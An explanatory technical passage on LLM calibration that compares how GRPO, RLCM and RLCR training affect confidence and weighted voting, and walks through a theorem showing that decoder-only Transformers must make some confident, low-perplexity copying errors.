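In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For most methods, they measured confidence with a probe of the model's hidden states, not with likelihood. GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.3% to 62.1%, while the calibration error rose from 10.1 to 13.0 percentage points.

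The researchers' averages only partly support their claim that training on final answers alone is a cause of overconfidence. Overconfidence accounted for 6.6 points of the average calibration error before GRPO and 6.5 after it, so the increase in average error came from underconfidence. Overconfidence did grow on AIME 2024, from 8.9 to 10.8 points, and on AIME 2025, from 15.5 to 19.5. GRPO lowered the calibration error on the code, logic and science benchmarks.

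One of the other methods, C²GSPG, does take its confidence from the model's token probabilities. Its average calibration error on the mathematics benchmarks was 23.2 points, nearly all of it overconfidence, although its accuracy of 61.8% was close to GRPO's. This calibration error does not show whether the same probabilities could rank candidate solutions to the same question.

Weighted voting comes closer to testing that. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, RLCM, and with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence in words. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

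| Training method | Single sample | Plain voting | Voting weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| RLCM | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| RLCR | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

The GRPO and RLCM models were almost equally accurate on a single try, but weighting votes by confidence added 1.5 points for RLCM and only 0.4 for GRPO, and it lowered accuracy for RLCR. Single-sample accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model's confidence will be. RLCM led GRPO by 2.5 points in weighted voting, but it already led by 1.4 points in unweighted voting, so the confidence weights account for less than half of the lead.

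RLCM adds a second reward to the one for a correct answer. The program cuts a trace at several points, has the model answer immediately from each, and estimates how often those answers are correct. The extra reward is the probe's average confidence at the points where at least half of the answers are correct, minus its average confidence at the other points. If every point in a trace meets this threshold, the second average counts as zero and the full average confidence is added as a bonus. If no point meets it, the average confidence is subtracted as a penalty. The method therefore also favours confidence differences between whole traces, which a weighted vote needs.

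These results measure how well a probe can read confidence from a trained model. They don't show whether reinforcement learning makes likelihood itself better or worse for selecting correct answers. Researchers could test this by sampling answers to the same questions from the model before and after reinforcement learning, then comparing the within-question AUROC of the log-probabilities.

Further training may also make confidence misleading. Microsoft made Phi-4-Reasoning by training Phi-4 further on reasoning traces. The most confident traces from Phi-4-Reasoning did badly in Pathak and colleagues' ratings, but Phi-4 did not have this problem.

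### A limit in principle

Better training cannot remove every confident mistake from the kind of Transformer that Veličković and colleagues analyse. In their proof, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string, writing the most probable bit at each position.

The proof requires the network to be a decoder-only Transformer, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its position embeddings, which tell the network where each token is, must be compact, meaning that their values stay within a closed and bounded range. Most methods in use, including the popular rotary embeddings, satisfy this condition. The proof also requires that no probability fall below some tiny positive minimum.

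Suppose there is an infinite string α whose beginnings the model copies correctly at every length, and the model gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string β of N bits that the model copies incorrectly, although

log-perplexity of β < −log(1 − γ) + ε

The log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the correct bits of β. The argument has three steps:

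1. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that the network's output is continuous. If two prompts have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of positions, the output probabilities are almost the same.
2. Take the first N bits of α and flip one of them to get β. In a long enough string, one bit is a tiny share of the prompt, so the model still writes α when it should copy β. It gets the flipped bit wrong.
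3. Only that bit has a low probability. Its contribution to the average is at most a constant divided by N, so it disappears as N grows.

The inequality printed in the third step has a sign error, which requires an absolute value to be less than a negative number. The argument still works because continuity allows the difference between the outputs to be arbitrarily small.

Averaging makes a single mistake harder to detect in a longer sequence. Suppose the model gives the flipped bit in β a probability of 0.001 and each correct bit 0.99. The perplexity of β is then 2.01 for 10 bits, 1.08 for 100 and 1.017 for 1,000, compared with 1.010 for α at any length. The sum of the log-probabilities does not have this problem, because it is about 6.9 lower for β than for α at every length.

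In the theorem, the correct copy of β has low perplexity, but the model fails to generate it. A selector would score the wrong copy that the model does generate. The same continuity argument implies that this copy also has low perplexity, since the model assigns each of its bits a probability close to 1 − γ or higher.

Sampling does not necessarily help. Veličković and colleagues show that when the model samples its answer to β, the chance of writing anything other than α is at most N(γ + ε). With 100 bits and γ + ε = 0.001, at least 90% of the samples would be the same wrong copy, so majority voting would return it too.

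The theorem proves only that such strings exist. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and just 100 of them differ from α in a single position. The proof guarantees errors close to α, but it does not establish how often a user would ask about such a string or how long a string must be before a particular model fails. It also compares two different prompts, so it gives no estimate of how often a wrong candidate outranks a correct one for the same question.

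The researchers tested for the effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by asking it to copy either a row of 0s or the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew longer, their perplexities moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The pattern was noisy because the model sometimes began to end its answer early. The effect can therefore occur in a real language model, but the researchers chose the strings to produce it.

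Another of their experiments compared versions of one model instead of candidate answers. They trained a small Transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved it every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and an accuracy score was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

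Confident errors can give a more accurate model a higher perplexity than a less accurate one. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has 0.42. A developer who pools candidates from several models could have the same problem, because a difference in perplexity may reflect how confident each model usually is.
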